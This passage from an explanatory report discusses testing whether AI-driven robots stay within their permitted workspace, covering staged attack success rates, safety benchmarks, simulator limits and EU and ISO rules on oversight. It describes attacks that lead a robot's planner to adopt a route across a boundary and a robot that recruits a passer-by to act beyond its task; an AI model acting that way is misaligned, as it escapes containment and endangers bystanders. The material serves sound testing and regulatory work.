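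They also recommend measuring an attack at each stage. Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get a robot over a line. The planner adopts a route across in 40 of them, and the robot actually crosses in 10. The planning-level success rate is 40% and the execution-level rate is 10%, so something downstream stopped three quarters of the bad plans. Reporting only the 10% would hide how often the planner adopts a bad route, and therefore how much containment depends on the downstream layer. Because a robot that never moves would block every attack, reports on a defence should also cover false stops, delays and lost work.

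Several benchmarks from 2026 test robots for accidents instead of attacks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) rescored existing simulated tasks on the whole movement, not just the result. Among 15 control models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, between 18% and 28% of episodes were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The violations included pressing too hard, disturbing other objects and nearly dropping things. These are different from leaving a workspace, but the results show that a high success rate is not evidence of safe movement.

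*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) varied the scene, the camera view and the wording of the command across 66 basic scenarios. Changes to the scene or the view reduced safety far more than changes to the wording did, which is a reason to spend more of the test sequence above on moved posts and blocked cameras than on rephrased requests. Weaker models also tended to fail dangerously instead of cautiously, so a contractor can't assume that a confused robot will stop.

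*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) criticises earlier work for mostly using simple, inanimate obstacles on a table. It tested eight models in more varied scenes, and a program can generate new scenes.

Benchmarks like these measure failures per episode, but testing a containment claim requires failures per hour. If an episode lasts a minute, 1,000 episodes cover less than 17 hours of work, and 30,000 hours would take 1.8 million episodes.

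### What a simulator gets wrong

A simulator could run 1.8 million episodes without anyone getting hurt. But Liu and colleagues warn that simulators often idealise vision, physical motion, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops. These are almost exactly the factors that determine how much margin a robot needs.

Suppose a simulated yard has dry ground and a delay of 0.1 s. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 0.1 m for the delay, 0.5 m for braking and 0.3 m for position error, so with a margin of 0.9 m it stops in time in every run. In the real yard, the delay is 0.5 s and the clay is wet, so the robot needs 1.8 m. It could end up 0.9 m onto the footpath even after a million successful simulated stops. More runs would not help, because they would all assume the same short delay and dry ground.

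Liu and colleagues suggest starting with large, repeatable tests in a simulator, then testing with real sensors, and finally testing a complete robot. For dangerous tests on real machines, they recommend cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. The full-speed approach can't follow the advice about speed, so the other precautions matter even more. For the yard robot, the simulator is most useful for finding unusual combinations of events, which the contractor can then test on real clay.

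### What current rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes close to legally requiring a boundary. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, quote its requirement that a machine shall not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The regulation anticipates machines with varying levels of autonomy whose behaviour changes over time. Outside bodies check whether machines meet its safety requirements. Driverless cars and drones fall under other rules.

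The quoted clause's mention of a task is useful because it could cover a robot that stays in its space but asks a passer-by to fetch a tool. But the clause doesn't specify a failure rate or mention an attacker. A robot that leaves its space once in 100 hours and one that leaves once in 10,000 hours both violate the clause, so an inspector who wants to compare them before a sale needs another method.

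The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers part of how to test such a claim for industrial robots. Perlo and colleagues describe the standard as guidance on assessing risks, reducing them with controls, safety functions and stopping functions, and certifying a safe design. An international standard isn't in itself a law, and a factory arm is an easier case than a robot that chooses its own route through a yard.

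Perlo and colleagues find that the largest gap is in certification. Cars mostly stay on roads, but future robots may enter homes, shops and schools, and no established process certifies a machine for such a range of places. They think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locks to evaluate AI agents, and it isn't clear which regulator should be responsible. They also find few reliable benchmarks for robots and no law requiring developers to use them. They want evaluations to cover, among other things, whether a robot keeps to its stated operating area. More benchmarks exist now than when they wrote in 2025, but a benchmark for handling kitchen objects doesn't test whether a robot stays within that area.

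The rules for monitoring robots after sale are also vague. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be stored for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, although a manufacturer that keeps the data for a year seems to satisfy both. Their other objection is harder to answer. The regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times to keep it safe, but it is unclear whether this means stepping in while the machine moves or sending it new software later. The difference matters to the contractor because an emergency stop leaves the tested robot unchanged, while new software may invalidate its test hours.
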